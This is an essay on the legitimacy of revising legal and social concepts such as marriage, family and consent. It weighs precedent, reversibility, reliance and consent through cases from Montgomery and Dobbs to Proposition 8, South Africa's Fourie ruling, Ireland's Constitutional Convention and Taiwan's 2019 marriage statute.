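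The Supreme Court revised the concept of consent in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). In 1985 the Lords had treated how much doctors tell a patient as a matter of medical judgement. In *Montgomery*, a doctor had not told a diabetic woman that she risked complications in a normal delivery, or that she could have a caesarean instead. The court held that the doctor should have told her, partly because patients now expect to take part in such decisions. Burrows lists this among several cases in which the court overruled a precedent without mentioning the Practice Statement. He would like judges to say when they use the power to overrule, so that the parties and later courts can see whether they have met the conditions for it.

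In *Stare decisis and the rule of law*, Waldron gives a layered argument for why a court should hesitate to abandon a decision it thinks wrong, starting with the judge who made that decision. Suppose she was the first to decide whether a tenant's unmarried partner was family. Fidelity to law required her to work out, as far as she could, what existing law implied for the case. The principle of generality required her to decide it under a rule that would also cover other couples, not as a favour to this one. Later judges then have what Waldron calls institutional responsibility. If they ignore her rule, her claim to have applied a general one becomes a pretence. They should also follow the principle of constancy and not overturn precedents lightly.

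Waldron does not think this case for precedent is absolute. He acknowledges that following a bad decision can be unjust to someone who should have won, and that lawyers spend a lot of effort finding and interpreting old cases. His argument also favors whichever rule is currently in force. It would have been a reason for caution about widening "family" and, once courts had widened it, about narrowing it again.

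### Reliance, and the American abortion cases

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a woman's right to an abortion. The Court reconsidered that decision in *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992) and kept its central holding. It asked whether the rule had proved unworkable, whether removing it would be unfair to people who had relied on it, whether later law had made it obsolete, and whether the facts behind it had changed. These questions are not directly about whether *Roe* was right.

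The U.S. Supreme Court overruled both decisions in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the majority began with that question. It considered the nature of the earlier error, the quality of the reasoning, whether the rule was workable, its effect on other areas of law, and whether anyone had concretely relied on it. It called *Roe* "egregiously wrong" and far outside any reasonable interpretation of the Constitution. If Reed's principle is sound, the majority needed a claim this strong, because otherwise it would merely have been preferring its own view to that of the 1992 majority. But Americans had been arguing for half a century about whether *Roe* was a reasonable reading. A procedure for undoing revisions therefore cannot always avoid the dispute about content it was meant to bypass.

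The two decisions differ most sharply over reliance. The justices in *Casey* thought people had relied on *Roe*, even though few plan a particular abortion far in advance. They reasoned that for two decades people had formed relationships and made choices about their lives on the understanding that abortion would be available if contraception failed, and that a generation had grown up with *Roe*'s concept of liberty. The majority in *Dobbs* replied that courts are badly equipped to assess such effects, and counted only concrete reliance, such as reliance on contracts and property rights.

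People often rely on value concepts in the diffuse way that *Casey* described, and an effect can be large even if a court cannot measure it. But if diffuse reliance always counted heavily, injustices would become harder to overturn the longer they lasted. The Court upheld segregation in 1896, and many white Southerners had built their lives around it by the time the Court rejected "separate but equal" schools in 1954. Their reliance was real, but it did not justify keeping the rule.

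Reliance seems more useful for deciding how to undo a revision than whether to undo it. People who acted on a rule in good faith may have a claim to advance notice, to compensation, or to keep what they already have. A court can leave existing contracts and marriages in place while changing the rule for new ones, but it cannot preserve a woman's expectation that she could end a future pregnancy while also allowing her state to forbid abortion.

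A mistake is usually easier to undo early, because people tend to rely on a decision more as time passes. In their *Dobbs* dissent, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan observe that the Court overruled some of its past decisions before people had come to rely on them much. For example, the Court took only three years to abandon its 1940 ruling that public schools could compel pupils to salute the flag.

The *Dobbs* majority also complained that *Roe* had shut its opponents out of politics, because they could no longer persuade their elected representatives to pass the laws they wanted. Staszewski (2023), in *A Deliberative Democratic Theory of Precedent*, argues that precedent stimulates political debate by giving citizens a stable target to entrench or overturn. *Roe*'s opponents did campaign against it for 49 years and won, but they had to do so largely by influencing who became a judge, which is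 much less direct than electing a legislator. Staszewski condemns *Dobbs* as authoritarian, arguing that it replaced a compromise both sides could reasonably have accepted with a rule that lets one side impose its moral and religious views.

### What the power to undo is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as developing wild land. They showed that if we expect to learn more later, we should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step than its average result suggests, because once we take it we can't use what we learn to choose differently. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

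Suppose a revision has a 0.6 probability of being right. In each of two periods it yields +5 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, so its average value per period is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. Keeping the old concept yields 0. If people can find out after the first period whether the revision is right, they will keep it for the second period only if it is right, so the second period is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average.

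| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise irreversibly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Revise, then undo it if wrong | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Wait, and learn without trying it | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Being able to undo the revision adds 4 to its value, which is enough to make it worth trying. Waiting is even better if people can learn by watching someone else try it first. In 2008, for example, Californians could look at Massachusetts, where same-sex couples had been marrying since 2004. But if everyone waits, nobody learns anything, and a reversible trial is better than waiting.

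Reliance reduces this advantage. If undoing a wrong revision causes a loss of 5, the trial is worth 0 on average, no better than keeping the old concept. If the loss is 10, people gain nothing by going back, and the revision is worth −2, as if it were irreversible. A legislature could then have full power to repeal the revision but no good reason to do so.

These averages don't show who is harmed by the delay. If extending marriage to same-sex couples is right, the harm falls on the couples who have to wait while everyone else learns. The calculation also assumes that a trial will reveal the answer. Experience can show whether children suffer when same-sex couples marry, but it can't refute the belief that two women are by nature incapable of being married, so a trial period has no option value for resolving that objection.

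A legislature can make reversal the default with a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder for a trial period. The old penalty would have returned at the end of July 1970 if both Houses had not voted in December 1969 to make abolition permanent. Supporters therefore had to defend the reform again after four years' experience, while opponents did not need to win a majority for repeal. A sunset clause would work badly for marriage, though, because it is hard for a couple to plan for old age if their status may expire in five years.

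### California, 2008 to 2024

In May 2008 the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the state constitution gave same-sex couples the right to marry. Weddings began in June. In November about 52 per cent of voters approved Proposition 8, which amended the constitution to say that only marriage between a man and a woman was valid or recognised in California. About 18,000 same-sex couples had married in the meantime.

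In *Strauss v. Horton* (2009), the same court had to decide whether a bare majority of voters could make this change, and what would happen to those couples. Opponents of Proposition 8 argued that taking a basic right from a minority altered the constitution too fundamentally for an ordinary amendment, which campaigners can put to a vote by collecting signatures. They said it required the procedure for a constitutional overhaul, which starts with a two-thirds vote in the legislature or a constitutional convention. Six of the seven judges disagreed, reasoning that Proposition 8 reserved the name "marriage" for opposite-sex couples but left same-sex couples with nearly all the same state-law rights through domestic partnerships.

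All seven judges held that the existing marriages remained valid, because Proposition 8 didn't clearly apply to the past and the couples, their employers and their creditors had all relied on the court's own ruling. In 2004, by contrast, the court had voided the marriages of about 4,000 same-sex couples in San Francisco, because the city officials who married them had defied state law and had no authority to do it. The couples of 2008 had a better claim, since they had relied on the state's highest court.

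Voters had restored the old definition only in part. Under the wording of the constitution, no same-sex marriage was valid, but the state still recognised 18,000 of them. Two women who had married in October 2008 were still spouses, while their friends who had planned a December wedding could not marry. This was hard on the friends, but dissolving the existing marriages would have harmed the first couple without helping the second.

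Same-sex weddings resumed in 2013, after a federal court ruling against Proposition 8 took effect, but the proposition's text remained in the state constitution. In November 2024, about 63 per cent of voters chose to replace that text with a right to marry. Each side had kept the concept it was fighting for during those 16 years, so Californians could reverse themselves twice and still understand what they were voting on.

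### Is a revocable right secure enough?

Many same-sex couples in California hurried to marry before the November 2008 election, when voters could take away their right to do so. A right is worth less if the next vote might remove it, especially a right to make a lifelong commitment. The reversibility test seems to leave minorities permanently insecure, because their neighbours can always decide again whether they belong.

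Entrenchment, which protects a rule from ordinary majorities, can reduce this insecurity without making the rule permanent. Worley (2009), in *Deliberative Constitutionalism*, concludes that entrenched rights need not contradict provisionality, as long as people can still alter them through the more demanding procedure for amending a constitution.

California's procedure for amending its constitution gave same-sex couples almost no protection, since 52 per cent of voters were enough. The federal procedure is so demanding that, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Dobbs*, the country is usually stuck with a bad constitutional decision unless the Court corrects it. An intermediate rule might require two votes with an election between them, which would give voters time to reconsider and couples some warning.

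Gutmann and Thompson could reply that people may keep arguing about a right while it remains fully in force, and that a right becomes more settled each time it survives a challenge. This is a good answer for the abolition of slavery, but it is less reassuring for people who have just gained a right, because their right has survived few challenges and they may need protection most.

A defender of reversibility can also point out that permanence would protect bad rules as well as good ones. If Proposition 8 had been irrevocable, Californians could not have repealed it in 2024. One response is to make only guarantees of rights permanent. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. But this solution requires agreement about which rules guarantee rights and which take them away, and in the abortion dispute each side thinks the other's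 rule deprives someone of a basic protection.

The case for making a right harder to withdraw than to grant is stronger for marriage, because a couple who lose their marriage lose far more than an opponent does by living in a state that recognises it. California has no such rule for its new right to marry. Another simple majority of voters could repeal the 2024 amendment through the same process used to pass Proposition 8 in 2008.

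## Consent, and consent produced by the revision itself

Under the consent test, the people bound by a revised concept must agree to it, so we need to know what counts as agreeing. California voters approved one definition of marriage in 2008 and another in 2024. Both times the winners could say that the people had consented, although millions had voted no.

### What people count as consent

Consent is clearest when individuals agree to a revision themselves. If two business partners decide that "profit" in their contract will mean profit after tax, neither can complain later that the definition costs her money. But such agreement binds only the people who give it, and nobody could get it from everyone affected by a marriage law. Requiring everyone's agreement would also let any one person veto a revision, which is the objection critics raise against Gaus.

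A majority vote shows which definition more voters prefer. That is a decent reason to adopt that definition where the law needs a single one, but it doesn't show that the losers agreed. Their taking part in the vote doesn't show this either, although people sometimes say that anyone who votes accepts the method and therefore the result. A woman who voted against Proposition 8 to protect her own right to marry may have thought that nobody should be voting on that right, and voted only because staying at home would have been worse.

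Elected representatives can amend a proposal until more people can accept it, which voters in a referendum cannot do. But voters authorise representatives to make law in general, and rarely to revise a particular concept. A vote in parliament can settle what "marriage" means in statutes, but it is weak evidence that citizens agreed to the change.

People may also seem to consent by adopting a new usage. The judges who counted Olive Fox as her partner's family relied on this kind of adoption. But people can change how they talk without changing their minds. In their draft essay *Plain Language Politics*, Flanigan and Davis (2022) imagine a woman named Betty, who mentions that an illegal immigrant cleaned her gutters. James, a younger man with a college degree, tells her that no human is illegal. Betty doesn't want an argument about immigration, so she stops using the phrase in front of him.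 James thinks he has persuaded her, and neither of them learns what the other thinks about borders.

People may approve of a revision only after living with it. Reformers often count on this later approval, but the revision itself may have caused it.

Public-reason liberals avoid some of these difficulties by asking what reasonable citizens could accept, but nobody has then actually agreed to anything.

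### The people a concept classifies

Almost everyone uses the concept of disability, but it applies to only some people, and they have much more at stake. Flanigan and Davis discuss reformers who want the public to regard disability as a mere bodily difference rather than a bad one. The change might remove an insult, but it might also weaken support for disability benefits. A voter without a disability could approve of the change and lose nothing if support for benefits fell.

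Counting everyone's vote equally therefore seems to give disabled people too little say. But giving them a veto would cause other problems, because they disagree among themselves and the revision may change who belongs to the group. A government that narrowed the definition of disability and then consulted only the people who still met it would miss everyone who had just lost their benefits. It should consult everyone who meets either the old or the new definition.

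Being classified does not always give someone a special claim to be heard, either. The old law of rape classified husbands as men who could not commit that crime against their wives, but ending their immunity did not require their consent. A person's claim is stronger when they stand to lose a protection or status that others will keep. On this view, same-sex couples had a stronger claim to be heard on Proposition 8 than husbands and wives who felt that a wider definition would change the meaning of their own marriages. These spouses had a real interest in what the word meant, but they would have kept all their rights either way.

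When the concept being revised is "person", some of those affected cannot consent. Someone has to speak for infants and people with severe dementia, and perhaps for animals or fetuses, but deciding whom to represent already requires a view on who might be a person.

### Why control over concepts is dangerous

In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) argue that a liberal democracy should want philosophers to have little control over which concepts people adopt. Philosophers who want to improve our concepts often regret this lack of control.

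They start from the claim that societies can choose how much of this control anyone has. The World Health Organization regularly revises its classification of diseases, and a profession that controls its members' training and admission can ensure they adopt the changes. Courts and law schools do much the same for legal concepts. A state could extend such methods to the rest of life. The Nazis taught young people their concept of heroism through twelve years of newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks, without needing to define the word.

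Queloz and Bieber next ask who might end up with the power to change concepts. The political theorist Judith Shklar defended what she called the liberalism of fear, which limits what powerful people can do to weaker ones because history shows how cruel the powerful can be. Queloz and Bieber conclude that an institution should have only as much control over concepts as we are willing to risk in the wrong hands, however well the first people to hold that control would use it. They also answer the objection that making concepts hard to change protects oppressors, since many of our concepts are already oppressive. They reply that the already powerful tend to capture new powers, and that these are often the people who benefit from the oppressive concepts.

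Another objection is that imposing a concept is milder than imposing a belief, since people can still decide for themselves when the concept applies. But a government could design a concept of legitimacy whose criteria it was certain to meet, and anyone who used that concept would have to conclude that the government was legitimate.

The last step of the argument concerns an imagined democracy with a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering, which carries out the voters' decisions about concepts and can make everybody adopt them. The first decisions might be perfectly democratic. But they would affect how voters understood their interests and which uses of power they thought legitimate, so later votes would partly reflect the ministry's earlier work. Power would then be producing the consent that is supposed to limit it. Engineered consent is agreement that someone produces by shaping the concepts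 people use to judge whether to agree, and Queloz and Bieber don't regard it as real consent.

They describe their reasons as pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can outweigh them, and think these reasons weaken as the degree of control falls. They accept central control in medicine and law, where people can be harmed if, for instance, two doctors mean different things by the same diagnosis. Even there, they want those in charge to keep to their own domain, announce revisions openly and be accountable, for example by facing election within their professional body.

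Keeping a concept to one domain is difficult. The World Health Organization listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until it approved a new edition of its classification in 1990. The classification was meant for professionals, but a diagnosis could influence how an employer or a court treated someone who had no vote in any medical association. A profession should therefore answer to the people its concepts classify as well as to its members.

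The legal definition of marriage also affects people far outside the legal profession. But citizens can still say the legislature got it wrong, and the statute doesn't change their idea of what makes a law legitimate. Queloz and Bieber's argument counts heavily against a marriage statute only if the state also tries to make the new definition the only one people can think with.

### Schools and campaigners

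Schools shape children's concepts deliberately, and few pupils have a choice about attending. Queloz and Bieber acknowledge that pupils have to absorb many concepts uncritically before they can learn to criticise them. They think liberal democracies accept this for arithmetic but are reluctant to teach ideas such as justice this way, because they respect people's freedom to understand those ideas differently. They admit that liberal thought offers few ways to draw a sharp line between the two kinds of concept.

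Marriage is a difficult case because schools can hardly avoid it. A teacher relies on one definition if she reads her class a story about a child with two married mothers, and may suggest another if she leaves out all such stories. A school can still teach the current definition as the law, and explain to older pupils what the law used to be and why some people preferred it. If those pupils later agree with the current definition, their agreement has some value because they knew enough to reject it.

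Queloz and Bieber's objection mostly doesn't apply to campaigners, who have no power to enforce a concept and must persuade people to use it. But Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, cites proposals from some supporters of conceptual engineering to persuade only a few high-profile speakers whom others imitate. Everyone else would then pick up the concept without considering the arguments for it.

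Kitsik objects to this even when the reformers are benevolent and the new concept would help people think better. People have a claim to govern how they form their own beliefs, much as they have a claim to decide what happens to their bodies. They can reasonably feel that reformers have violated this claim if the reformers could have persuaded them openly but instead used assumptions about how minds work to shape their concepts without consulting them. Kitsik compares such reformers to a doctor who wants a patient to have an operation and says that 99 per cent of patients survive it, instead of openly recommending it and explaining why. Reformers do not violate people's claim if they propose a concept, explain how it should affect people's thinking and let them refuse it.

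Kitsik also thinks this objection can be outweighed. Reformers might say that if they don't shape people's concepts, chance or malicious people will. Kitsik replies that reformers could instead teach people how concepts influence them. Reformers might also say that society benefits when its members think more clearly, but that reason alone would also justify secretly playing lectures on quantum mechanics to people while they sleep, so reformers need a reason specific to their project.

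Kitsik illustrates this with two imagined campaigns. In the first, activists try to stop people from calling a heavy football defeat rape, because the metaphor encourages the idea that victims should have fought harder. They publish their arguments, but they also shun people who use the metaphor and press editors to remove it. In the second, activists want "woman" and "man" to mean people whom society disadvantages or advantages, respectively, because of features connected with reproduction, hoping to make inequality more noticeable. They lobby institutions to require the new usage and dismiss objections as a conservative backlash.

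Kitsik thinks the first campaign is probably justified and the second is less so, partly because the metaphor supports beliefs that are clearly false and harmful, while people can reasonably disagree about how best to think about gender. That reason depends on the content of the beliefs, and either side in the marriage dispute could say that the other's beliefs are clearly false. The campaigns also differ in a way that does not depend on who is right. Someone who gives up the metaphor can still say whatever they like about football and about rape, but someone whose employer requires the revised gender terms can no longer use the ordinary words at work, even to explain why they prefer them.

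### Correcting people who disagree

Flanigan and Davis argue more broadly against trying to win political arguments by revising concepts. They say it often backfires, because people resist ideas that seem to come from their opponents, and that it gives educated elites more influence than everyone else. They also find it disrespectful. James, for example, implies that Betty doesn't understand the word "illegal", when she understands it well and disagrees with him about immigration. Flanigan and Davis make the same criticism of conservatives who say that marriage is a union of a man and a woman, instead of saying directly that the law should not let gay people marry.

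They recommend that people drop the disputed concept, describe the issue in words both sides understand the same way, and state their moral judgement openly. This is good advice for a debate, but less helpful when the law has to use some concept. They consider the objection that wives gained protection partly because reformers changed the concept of rape, and reply that reformers could have kept the old concept and created a separate offence for husbands. That might have protected wives equally well, but the law would still have implied that a husband who forced his wife to have sex had done something other than rape, which the reformers denied.

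Whether a revision is disrespectful also depends on how someone proposes it. A person who says "I know what you mean by that word, and I think we should use it differently" has not treated anyone as incompetent. The complaint applies mainly to people who present a proposal as a correction. Such people often think the stakes are too high to wait for agreement, but *What's Wrong with Conceptual Amelioration* (2026) argues that reformers tend to overstate how much conceptual change contributes to social change.

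### When people approve afterwards

Suppose a government imposes a new definition of marriage without consulting anyone, and thirty years later most people are happy with it. Defenders of the definition may say the public has now consented. But many of these people grew up with the definition and use it to judge whether the law is fair.

People's later approval of a conceptual revision is weak evidence that it was right if the revision itself influenced their judgement. Suppose the revision was as likely to be right as wrong. If it was right, there was a 90 per cent chance that most people would later approve of it. If it was wrong, the chance was still 80 per cent, because people would have learned to think with the new concept. Finding that most people approve then raises the probability that the revision was right from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Finding that most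 people disapprove would lower it to 33 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.3). Later rejection is stronger evidence than later approval because people reach it in spite of the new concept's influence.

The same doubt applies to people's satisfaction with the old concept. A Victorian wife who believed that her husband could not rape her had probably learned this from the society whose law denied her protection. If we ignored people's approval of the new concept but counted their approval of the old one, we would favour whichever concept came first.

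According to *Politics, Words, and Concepts*, once we have a concept we cannot get rid of it without something like brain surgery. If so, adults who live through a revision can still judge it by the old concept, which their grandchildren may never have learned. The adults' later approval should therefore count for more than their grandchildren's, although some of the adults will dislike the new concept merely because they are used to the old one.

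One possible repair is to ask whether people would still approve if they knew how the change came about. Queloz and Bieber discuss Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which children of the Beta caste are taught in their sleep to be glad that they are Betas. They hear the lesson 120 times, three times a week, for thirty months. A Beta who found this out might well stop trusting her contentment. But if the state had also shaped her idea of education, she might think this a good way to teach, and her approval would pass the test when it shouldn't. People can also disapprove of how a good change came about. Someone might think the judges should have left marital rape to Parliament and still be glad that they ended the husband's immunity. It is therefore better to ask about the concept and its history separately.

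We could also ask about the change without using the revised concept, as Flanigan and Davis recommend for political debate. A researcher could ask whether two women should inherit from each other and speak for each other in hospital, instead of asking whether they can be married. If people approve of all these rights, the new definition of "marriage" is probably not the only reason for their approval. This method works less well for the status of being married, which is hard to describe in neutral words.

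A third repair has to begin before the revision, when opponents write down in their own terms what they expect to go wrong. People check those predictions later. If opponents predict that fewer men and women will marry, the marriage register can show whether they were right, whatever concept of marriage people have by then. This seems the most reliable of the three methods, because the standard is set before the new concept can influence it. Like a trial period, though, it cannot settle an objection that involves no prediction.

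### What the losing side still needs

Queloz (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* that abandoning a concept closes off a pattern of reasoning. The losers in a political conflict have the most to fear from this, because they may need that reasoning to explain what they have lost. Tasioulas, quoted by Schliesser, accuses some political actors of trying to deprive their opponents "of a conceptual place on which to stand".

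A traditionalist who loses the argument over marriage needs to be able to say that the law is binding and also mistaken. If everyone around him treats the new definition as what the word means, he will sound as if he has misunderstood the word. He can state his objection by distinguishing civil marriage from marriage in his church.

A public revision will never have everyone's agreement, so the consent test has to require less than unanimity. People should have a real chance to refuse the revision before it takes effect, and those who would lose a protection or status should have more say than one vote each. Afterwards, people who still disagree should be free to use the old concept to explain why.

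## Redefining marriage by court, referendum and citizens' assembly

The United States, South Africa, Australia, Slovenia, Ireland and Taiwan have all opened marriage to same-sex couples, but through different procedures. Since the change was nearly the same in each country, differences in its legitimacy should come mostly from the procedure. The comparison is rough because these countries also have different constitutions and religious histories.

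### Obergefell and the question of who decides

In the cases that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), 14 same-sex couples and two men whose partners had died sued officials in Michigan, Kentucky, Ohio and Tennessee. One of the bereaved men, James Obergefell, wanted Ohio to recognise his marriage to John Arthur.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for five of the nine judges. He started from decisions that had protected the right to marry for interracial couples, prisoners and fathers who owed child support, and found four reasons why the Court had thought marriage so important: choosing whom to marry is part of personal autonomy, marriage supports a bond between two people unlike any other, it gives children's families recognition and stability, and the states have built much of their law around it. Kennedy argued that all four reasons apply equally to same-sex couples,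 reasoning by analogy as Lord Nicholls had done for "family" in *Fitzpatrick*. He added that excluding these couples from marriage denied them the equal protection of the laws.

Chief Justice John Roberts replied in dissent that the earlier cases had removed barriers to an institution everybody still understood as the union of a man and a woman. He thought the real question was who decides what marriage is. By his count, voters or legislators in eleven states and the District of Columbia had widened the definition, and the highest courts of five more states had done so under their own constitutions. He said he objected to "five lawyers" imposing the new definition on everyone else, not to the definition itself.

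The majority opinion does fairly well on reason-giving. Kennedy answered the objection that fewer men and women would marry, calling it unrealistic and noting that the states had offered no foundation for it. But he never explained why marriage should be limited to two people, and Roberts observed that most of the majority's reasons would also support a marriage of three. The opinion also relies more on liberty than on equality. Kennedy wrote of a freedom to define and express one's identity, which is close to the ideal of a self-chosen life that Rawls excluded from public reason. The equality argument was easier to justify to opponents, but Roberts could fairly complain that the majority hardly developed it.

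The states had asked for more time for public debate. Kennedy answered that there had already been referendums, legislative debates, countless studies and more than 100 briefs from outside groups. Roberts replied that debate is not a requirement for judges to check off before they impose their own view. He was right that a long debate doesn't amount to consent, especially when many states had voted to keep the old definition. But the debate gave the judges arguments from both sides that the litigants alone might not have supplied.

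Kennedy also considered moving more slowly, by deciding case by case which benefits same-sex couples should receive. He rejected this because couples would go without many of the rights of marriage in the meantime. Roberts said he might have viewed the case differently if it had challenged the denial of particular benefits, such as hospital visits.

### Fourie and the twelve-month deadline

Marié Fourie and Cecelia Bonthuys wanted to marry in South Africa, where the common law defined marriage. In *Fourie v Minister of Home Affairs* (2004), the Supreme Court of Appeal widened that definition and declined to suspend its order. The government appealed.

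In *Minister of Home Affairs and Another v. Fourie and Another* (2005), all the judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court agreed that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was unconstitutional, but they disagreed about the remedy. Justice Albie Sachs, writing for the majority, gave Parliament twelve months to correct the law. If Parliament did nothing, the words "or spouse" would automatically be added to the Marriage Act's vows, after "or husband".

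The state had argued that the public had not had its say. Sachs replied by citing the record of the South African Law Reform Commission, an official body that advises on legislation. The commission had received 145 written responses to a questionnaire in 2001. It later received 230 submissions on a further paper, which it also discussed at eight workshops. It then replaced its original options with a new proposal that tried to accommodate religious objectors, under which one marriage act would cover all couples and another would remain for opposite-sex couples only.

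Sachs thought legislation would give couples a more secure status than a court order, and that wider public acceptance would promote equality. He refused to create a temporary form of marriage for the intervening year because it would have had a "twilight" character. He also said Parliament could not achieve equality by abolishing civil marriage for everyone or by creating a separate status that implied inferiority.

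Justice Kate O'Regan disagreed only about the delay. She argued that judges had made the common-law definition, so judges should correct it. Parliament would remain free to legislate afterwards, and people who win a constitutional case should normally get what they asked for. She acknowledged that an Act of Parliament might seem more democratic, but held that a court order gets its legitimacy from giving effect to the constitution. The Mail & Guardian's *Govt to respect gay marriage ruling* (2005) describes applause in the courtroom fading as people learned about the wait.

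Parliament passed the Civil Union Act in November 2006, by 230 votes to 41. The Act let any couple, same-sex or opposite-sex, enter a union and call it either a marriage or a civil partnership. The old Marriage Act remained in force for opposite-sex couples.

The legislators could not refuse the revision, since same-sex marriage would have become law even if they had done nothing. Their vote therefore shows that they consented to the wording and arrangements, but it is little evidence of whether they agreed with the change. O'Regan's order would have left them the same choices without making same-sex couples wait. But it would have changed the law before elected representatives had voted on how to do so, and Sachs had some reason to think that a law they had written themselves would be harder to dismiss as the judges' invention. The automatic default was the best part of his order, because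 it prevented a hostile or busy Parliament from delaying the change beyond one year.

### Australia's postal survey and Slovenia's veto

In 2017 the Australian government asked every enrolled voter by post whether the law should change to allow same-sex couples to marry. Answering was voluntary and the result did not bind Parliament. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Marriage Law Postal Survey* (2017), 79.5 per cent of about 16 million people responded, and 61.6 per cent of valid answers were Yes. Every state and territory had a Yes majority, from 57.8 per cent in New South Wales to 74 per cent in the Australian Capital Territory. Religion Clause's *Australian Government Survey By Mail Favors Same-Sex Marriage* (2017) reports that 17 of the 150 electoral divisions voted No.

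The process took less than three months. The first forms went out on 12 September, the result came on 15 November, and Parliament changed the law on 7 December. But voters had answered a question about a principle, with no bill attached. Legislators settled the wording and the religious exemptions afterwards, so a Yes vote was not consent to any particular version of the law.

Some people also had much less chance to answer than others. Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the postal survey*, a Senate committee report, gives a participation rate of 50.1 per cent in Lingiari, a vast electorate in the Northern Territory where about 42 per cent of people are Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. An Aboriginal council asked residents of town camps around Alice Springs and heard that nobody without a post office box had received a form. The statistics bureau opened collection points and offered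 telephone and online responses. The survey did not create the problem, since Lingiari's turnout had also been low at the 2016 election, but voting by post was poorly suited to people without postal addresses.

Scrutiny was also lighter than at an election. Observers could watch only some stages and reported to the head of the statistics bureau. But they checked how staff had read about 607,000 forms. In a sample of over 311,000 forms coded by machine, both observers disagreed with the coding only once. The count was evidently accurate, so the stronger objections concern who took part and what they were asked.

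Slovenian voters rejected a wider definition of marriage in a 2015 referendum. The National Assembly had passed the law in March, and opponents collected signatures to force a vote. The constitution forbids referendums on laws that remove a violation of human rights, and the Assembly tried to block the vote on that ground. The Constitutional Court allowed it because no court had yet found that the old definition violated anyone's rights. In December, 63.5 per cent voted against the law, on a turnout of 36 per cent. This defeated the law because the majority against it included at least a fifth of all eligible voters, as Slovenia requires.

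In July 2022 the Constitutional Court held by six votes to three that excluding same-sex couples from marriage was unconstitutional discrimination. The judges gave the Assembly six months to amend the law but let couples marry straight away, which combined Sachs's deadline with O'Regan's immediate relief. The Assembly complied in October.

Slovenians who had voted No could reasonably ask what their victory had achieved. The court could reply that the voters had rejected one statute and had no power to decide what the constitution required. That answer is legally sound, but it would have been better to give it in 2015. If judges may later hold that a minority has a right regardless of the result, they should settle the question before the vote, so that nobody campaigns for months over something voters cannot decide.

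### Ireland's convention and two referendums

The Irish constitution can change only by referendum, and the government believed that same-sex marriage required a change. It first sent the question to the Constitutional Convention, a type of citizens' assembly. Such assemblies are chosen largely by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The Convention had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair.

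It considered marriage over one weekend in April 2013, after the public had sent in more than a thousand submissions. Members heard from lawyers, campaigners for the change, opponents including the Catholic bishops' conference, and two adults raised by same-sex couples. They discussed the evidence in small groups and then voted by secret ballot. Seventy-nine per cent voted to allow same-sex marriage and 19 per cent voted against. A similar majority wanted the constitution to require the change rather than only permit it, and 81 per cent wanted new laws on parentage and guardianship to go with it.

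Legislators passed a law on children and family relationships in April 2015, a month before the referendum. This mattered for reason-giving because opponents were campaigning largely about adoption and surrogacy, and supporters could answer that Parliament had already dealt with most adoption law separately. On 22 May, 62 per cent voted for a short amendment that let two people marry "without distinction as to their sex". Turnout was 60.5 per cent, and only one of 43 constituencies voted No. The first weddings took place in November, 31 months after the Convention's weekend.

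The Convention made both sides state their case before people who had not already chosen a side, and it put the people the revision would classify in the same room as those who would vote on it. A third of its ninety-nine members were politicians, who might have dominated the discussion. Ninety-nine people meeting for two days cannot consent on behalf of a country, but the Convention didn't need to supply consent because the referendum did.

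In March 2024 Irish voters rejected a proposal to widen the constitutional concept of the family. The constitution protects "the Family", which Irish courts had taken to mean a family based on marriage. In 2021 a citizens' assembly on gender equality had recommended extending this protection beyond the marital family. A parliamentary committee proposed wording close to that recommendation, but the government instead asked voters to recognise families founded on marriage "or on other durable relationships".

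Nobody could say with confidence which relationships were durable. Ministers said the courts would decide, but voters wanted to know how the change would affect inheritance, immigration and tax before they agreed to it. The government had also skipped the usual committee scrutiny of the bill. About 68 per cent voted No, on a turnout of 44 per cent, although every large party had supported a Yes vote.

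The government's change to the assembly's wording does not fully explain why the amendment lost. Voters rejected a separate amendment on care by an even larger margin on the same day, the campaign was short, and some people voted No because they wanted more than the government offered. The assembly's own phrase, "not limited to the marital family", was not much more precise. Still, the amendment failed the reason-giving test because the government could not explain what would change. Nor did the assembly's recommendation support the new wording, since its members had never discussed it.

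### Taiwan, where voters and judges disagreed

Taiwan's Constitutional Court held in May 2017 that the Civil Code violated the freedom to marry and the right to equality because it did not let two people of the same sex form a permanent, exclusive union. It gave the legislature two years to act and let it choose the form of the law. If the legislature missed the deadline, same-sex couples could register their marriages under the existing Code. The order closely resembled the one in *Fourie*.

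Opponents then used Taiwan's new, more permissive referendum law to put the issue to voters in November 2018. About 72 per cent agreed that the Civil Code should restrict marriage to a man and a woman, and 61 per cent agreed, on a separate question, to protect same-sex couples' life together by some means outside the Code's marriage rules. About two-thirds rejected a proposal from supporters to write same-sex marriage into the Code. Turnout was about 55 per cent.

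The voters could not overturn the ruling, because a referendum of this kind ranks below the constitution, but legislators could not comfortably ignore over seven million people. In May 2019, a week before the deadline, they left the Code unchanged and passed a separate statute named after the ruling, Interpretation No. 748. The title does not mention marriage, but one article lets couples apply to register a marriage. At first the statute allowed someone to adopt only a partner's biological child, but legislators extended it to joint adoption in 2023.

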